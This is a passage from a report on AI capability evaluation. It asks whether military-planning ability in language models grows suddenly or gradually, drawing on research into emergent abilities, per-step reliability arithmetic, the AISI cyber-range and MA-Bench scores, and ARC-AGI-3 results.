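OpenAI's criteria may help explain the omission. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company counts an ability as a risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Conventional planning does badly on measurability, because nobody has measured the uplift, and on novelty, because armies have planned operations for centuries. A threshold would also be hard to define, because moving 600 civilians by sea takes much the same planning skills as moving 600 soldiers.

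Developers also set rules for how customers may use their models. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reports that Anthropic's updated usage policy, which takes effect on 12 November 2026, restricts weapons development. Providers' content filters can stop a planning brief partway through, as they did in *MA-Bench*. These rules and filters restrict particular requests but, unlike a capability threshold, don't commit a company to finding out what a model enables people to do.

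The omission may also make the risk easier for legislators to overlook. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

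## Whether planning ability grows suddenly or gradually

Repeated tests will reveal planning ability while it is still weak if it grows gradually, but if it grows suddenly, one model could fail the tests and its successor could pass them, leaving no early warning. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 argument by Ganguli and colleagues that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as developers train larger models.

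Growth can be sudden in three senses:

- Against training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, growth is sudden if an ability stays flat over a wide range of compute and then jumps.
- Against calendar time, growth is sudden if the best available model improves a lot within a few months.
- In what users notice, growth is sudden if a model goes quickly from being useless for a task to being worth relying on.

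Planning ability can grow gradually with training compute but suddenly from one release to the next. Suppose a model's score on a planning test rises by five points every time training compute doubles. If a developer doubles compute with each release, each new model gains five points. If one release uses 64 times as much compute as the last, the score rises by 30 points at once, although the relationship with compute hasn't changed. A harbour master may not notice any improvement until the plans are good enough to use without redoing them.

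### The claim that abilities emerge

The debate about sudden growth was first about training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Researchers cannot predict such an ability by extending the trend from the smaller models, because those models score no better than chance.

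Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. The largest GPT-3 model also failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

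Some techniques also helped only large models. Asking a model to reason in steps before answering did not improve results for models below roughly 100 billion parameters. This matters for planning because the tests with stacked blocks showed that models plan much better when they reason at length.

Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the amount of compute needed for an ability to appear, and later results supported this. A 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's LLaMA family used less compute than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 but scored higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to law.

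### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires a model to get $L$ tokens right, such as the digits of a sum, and the model has a probability $p$ of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is

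$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^L$$

If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability $p$, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the share of fully correct answers from 3% to 17% to 59%. Improvement therefore looks sharp when only perfect answers get credit, even though the average number of correct digits rises steadily from 2.5 to 3.5 to 4.5.

They tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted wrong symbols instead of perfect answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. They also gave the models many more questions and found that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance. A small test can make a weak model look completely unable to do the task, because a model that is right 0.2% of the time has about an 82% chance of getting all of 100 questions wrong.

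"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reviewed the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One required the answer to match the target exactly, and the other required the model to give the correct option the highest probability. The paper also produced apparent jumps in the abilities of image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by using a strict enough score.

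Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that exact matching could hide gradual gains, and found that on six tasks small models became more likely to produce the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation incomplete, because it does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above chance when it does, or allow anyone to predict when the final score will rise. Quanta Magazine reported similar reservations from other scientists.

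### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

The strongest reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mix of text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

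On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, two exams and two sets of math word problems, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores started to climb. For the two exams, the pattern remained when the researchers used smoother measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

They also used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, with lower being better. The score improved before the threshold, but this can happen without the model learning any answers. Giving each of four options a 25% chance earns 0.75, and the models did no better than this before their loss reached 2.2. A smoothly improving Brier score therefore doesn't prove that an ability was growing all along.

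This is good evidence that some abilities have a real starting point, but in these results they improve gradually after it. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this mix of text and this way of dividing it into tokens, and Du and colleagues warn that larger models may not bring new thresholds.

More recent work complicates both positions. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of different sizes on addition. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers that set their starting point and the order of their examples. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they split into those that had learned a general method and those that had not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could easily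 see a sudden jump.

They found the same split in real language models. They took 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset part of each, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20%, all scored around or above chance. The split also appeared in the probabilities the copies gave to the right answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

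However, the two groups differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, which is very different from learning to plan. Training hundreds of copies of a leading model would cost far too much, so nobody knows how much luck affects the models that people use.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in miniature models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Part of the disagreement is over what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under a pass-or-fail score but smooth under a finer one. For planning, the answer depends on what the plan is for. An evacuation plan that brings out 500 of 600 people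 is still very useful, so partial credit is fair. But a plan that omits refuelling the ships may strand everybody after the first sailing, however good the rest of it is.

### A plan with twenty steps

The formula for perfect answers applies to any plan that fails if a single step is wrong. Suppose a plan has 20 such steps and the model gets each one right or wrong independently of the others.

| Reliability per step | Average steps right out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right | Longest plan with about an even chance of success |
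|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 18 | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19 | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% | 69 steps |

The average number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, while the chance of a fully correct plan rises from almost zero to more than four in five. A user who needs a complete plan would see a useless tool become a good one, even though a tester counting correct steps would see steady improvement throughout.

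Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula behind the last column. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, the length of task that it completes with probability $s$ is

$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

When a model is already highly reliable at each step, a small gain lets it complete much longer plans. Going from 98% to 99% per step doubles the length of plan it has an even chance of completing, from about 34 steps to 69. The researchers point out that the length of task a model can complete may therefore grow exponentially even while its gains on each step get smaller. At the time, METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had found that this length was doubling about every seven months for software tasks. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since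 2024 at 89 days.

In real plans, steps are not independent, and mistakes can be caught. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and a checker finds and fixes half of its errors, 95% of steps end up correct, and the chance of a fully correct 20-step plan rises from 12% to 36%. A checker that fixes nine errors in ten raises the chance to 82%. A simple program could catch that many errors in sailing times and passenger numbers, but not in the estimate of the crowd.

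Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose a model understands half of the situations it meets and gets 99% of the steps right in those, but only 81% in the others. It averages 90% per step, but about 42% of its 20-step plans are fully correct, compared with 12% if every situation were equally hard. A headquarters that knew only the average would badly underestimate how often the model produces a fully correct plan, and would have trouble telling which plans to trust.

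A model's mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total. Almost every model did the first step nearly perfectly, but in the main trial, where models answered without reasoning first, even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more errors later. This happened with larger models too, but not with models trained to reason before answering.

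This experiment measured how well models carry out a plan that the researchers supplied. A model that writes a long plan itself also builds on its own earlier text. If it misreads the number of seats at the beginning, the sailing times, boarding groups and fuel estimates that follow may all be wrong. These later errors don't change an all-or-nothing score, because the plan has already failed, but they reduce the number of correct steps and give a human checker more to fix.

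### A measured parallel with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured both kinds of score in computer security. Its exercise on a simulated company network has 32 steps. With a fixed amount of computation, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). No model finished the exercise. With more computation, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

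The institute reported in its April 2026 evaluation that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. The share of attempts that completed every step rose from zero to 30% with this one model, but the average had been climbing for well over a year. The three full completions account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps. The other seven attempts averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6 completed.

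The results also depart from the simple formula. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at its first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 21% of its attempts, and one that averaged 22 would finish about 46%. The institute observed lower rates for both. A few very hard steps near the end could explain the difference, but ten attempts are too few to be sure, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

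Counting steps therefore gave more warning than counting completions, but it would not have shown which model would be the first to finish. Military planning is harder to track this way because no program can check every step.

### Planning scores across models

MA-Bench, the mission analysis test with about 110 required points per scenario, offers the most direct evidence on military planning. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested three successive OpenAI models on it, each at several levels of reasoning effort.

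| Condition | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap between GPT-5.4 and Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.370 | 0.460 | 0.485 | 0.115 |
| 95% interval in the main test | 0.284 to 0.455 | 0.376 to 0.541 | 0.411 to 0.556 | |
| Low effort | 0.391 | 0.451 | 0.459 | 0.068 |
| High effort | 0.415 | 0.469 | 0.467 | 0.052 |

The main test suggests steady improvement that slows between Sol and Astra, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Astra varies with the test conditions. At high effort, the gap is less than half as large as in the main test, and Sol scores slightly higher than Astra. Without the word limit, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Astra is 0.069. The main test gives the largest of the four gaps, so it probably overstates the progress.

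The models could still differ in ability even though their intervals overlap, because much of the uncertainty comes from the scenarios, and a hard scenario lowers every model's score. Comparing two models scenario by scenario removes most of this effect. The team compared scores this way in its tests of effort and length, and the margins of error were only about 0.01 to 0.05. Anyone could do the same for the three OpenAI models, because the team has released the results for every brief.

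More reasoning helped surprisingly little. Across five models, going from low to high effort changed scores by at most 0.08, and some scores fell. Astra averaged 24 reasoning tokens at low effort and 3,533 at high effort, yet its score rose by less than 0.01. Long reasoning had let models solve formal puzzles that they otherwise failed. Mission analysis may benefit less because models mostly lose marks by leaving things out, and longer reasoning does not help them judge what the commander needs.

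The evidence on model size is weaker than it appears. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report that the stronger member of a model family won in three of four pairs, but "stronger" doesn't necessarily mean larger. One of the three wins, Astra's over GPT-5.4, repeats the comparison between generations. The other two are Claude Opus 5 over Claude Sonnet 5, by 0.12, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro over DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 0.05. The fourth pair, which the team counts as a tie, compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the models differ in age as well as size.

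Three scores from one developer cannot show whether planning ability grows suddenly. They fit a straight line, a curve that is levelling off, or the start of a much steeper rise. OpenAI does not publish how much compute it used to train these models, so nobody outside the company can plot the scores against compute. Each model also comes from a single main training run, and the work by Zhao and colleagues suggests that another run might have turned out differently. The weakest of the three scores 0.370, so any jump from no ability happened in older models. Researchers could look for such a jump by giving the same packets to models from 2023 to 2025 and to open models that come in several sizes. The DASH experiments can't replace this test because their tasks changed each time.

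MA-Bench's item-by-item scoring also makes sudden growth hard to see, because it gives partial credit for incomplete briefs. A stricter commander might accept only a brief that covers every critical point. The average scenario has about 48 of these, and the briefs in the main comparison met 57% of them, so practically no brief would pass. If models met 95% of the critical points, and each point were independent, about 9% of briefs would pass. At 99%, about 62% would. The pass rate could therefore stay near zero for years and then rise within a few releases, while the item-by-item score rose steadily.

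### A test where scores did jump

Scores on another test, ARC-AGI-3, rose much faster over part of 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March. It puts a system in a series of small game worlds, all of which people can solve, and gives it no instructions. The system has to find out by experiment how each world works and what counts as winning.

According to the foundation, the best score at release was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard conditions, which are the fairest for comparing models. In calendar time, this rise is sudden. MA-Bench shows no comparable rise over a similar set of models.

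This doesn't mean that planning ability will jump next. A system can try something in a game world, see what happens and try again, while a staff writing a mission analysis gets no such feedback. The games also have definite solutions, which makes them easier to train for. And a low score may hide partial ability, because a system that half understands a game may not finish any of its levels. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a test on which models do badly will stay hard for long. ARC-AGI-3 also tests whether a system can work out what the problem is when nobody has stated it, which planners need to do.

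Scores on formal planning tests rose almost as fast when o1-preview made the first large gains on the disguised block problems. A plan counted as correct only if every step worked, so some of the jump may come from many small improvements in individual steps, as well as from training the model to reason at length.

### Jumps that need no new base model

Developers usually build a finished product by adding further training and software to a base model, the model that comes out of pretraining. Planning ability could therefore rise quickly while the base model stays the same.

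Software can greatly affect a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. A military headquarters could add a routing program, a timetable checker and a searchable copy of the planning packet. These tools would fix errors in arithmetic and recall but would help less with facts that appear in no document, such as the condition of the second ship's engine.

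Training a model to reason can have an even larger effect. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly. R1, the version of the model trained to reason first, completed more than 100. The task was simple, so the size of the gain may not carry over to planning. But testing only DeepSeek-V3 would not have shown how much the model could do after further training.

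*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports a related argument that many supposedly emergent abilities come from learning from examples in the prompt and following instructions after further training, both of which improve predictably in larger models. If so, some apparent jumps in planning may happen when a model gets better at understanding what a user wants, rather than at planning.

Better data can also cause a sudden improvement. In the experiment on random variation, raising the share of exam questions from 5% to 20% took the small models from near-total failure to consistent answers in the right format. Few public texts pair a planning packet with a good mission analysis, so even a modest collection might help. MA-Bench's team notes that developers already use expert checklists to set rewards in training. A future model could therefore practise on the benchmark's published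 rubrics. If its score then rose sharply, the model might have become a better planner or just learned what the rubrics' writers like. Testing it on new scenarios by other experts could help show which had happened.

An improvement that came from real operational data would be the hardest for outsiders to notice. If the Pentagon goes ahead with its plan to have companies train models on classified material, the test scores would probably be secret, so outsiders might learn of an improvement only once the models were in use.

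Some apparent gains come only from changes in the test rules. Removing the word limit on MA-Bench raised Claude Opus 5's score by 0.185, which is more than the difference between GPT-5.4's and Astra's scores. Scores from different dates are therefore comparable only if the test conditions stayed the same.

### How much warning each pattern would give

Each pattern of growth would give a different amount of warning, depending on what testers measure.

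| How planning ability grows | Warning beforehand | What testers would need |
|---|---|---|
| The whole score rises steadily | Several releases | The same unpublished packets each time |
| Individual steps improve steadily, but complete plans rise steeply | Several releases from step scores, very little from complete plans | Separate scores for steps and whole plans |
| Ability stays at chance until a threshold, then climbs | None from the score before the threshold, some during the climb | Frequent tests during training, not only at release |
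| Success depends partly on the luck of the training run | Early successes in a few runs | Several runs of smaller models |
| New tools, training or data bring a jump | None from tests of the base model | Tests with the best available software, repeated after each major change |

A threshold like the one Du and colleagues found would be the hardest to anticipate from test scores alone. A developer would know its model's loss throughout training, but not the loss at which the ability would appear. Planning probably draws on many abilities, some of which improve steadily from the beginning, so a single sharp threshold for all of it seems unlikely. Even after a threshold, the ability would improve only with further training, so frequent tests during training could give some warning before release.

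Steep growth in complete plans seems more likely, because plans have many steps that depend on each other. It's also one of the easiest patterns to foresee if testers record the steps, though they would also need to work out what the trend means for users. A model that covers 90% of the required points may still be unreliable for a harbour master working alone, but it could already be very useful to a staff that can fill in the rest. An experienced staff would notice the improvement earlier, perhaps several releases before a novice could safely depend on the same model.

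Tests at release cannot measure improvements that come later. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, other people can fine-tune it or connect it to new tools without telling anybody. A tester could estimate how much the model might improve by giving it good tools and practice material before release, then comparing its score with the plain model's. For the port evacuation, that might mean adding a timetable program and a few worked examples from other ports, then checking whether the model's response now includes a question about the engine.
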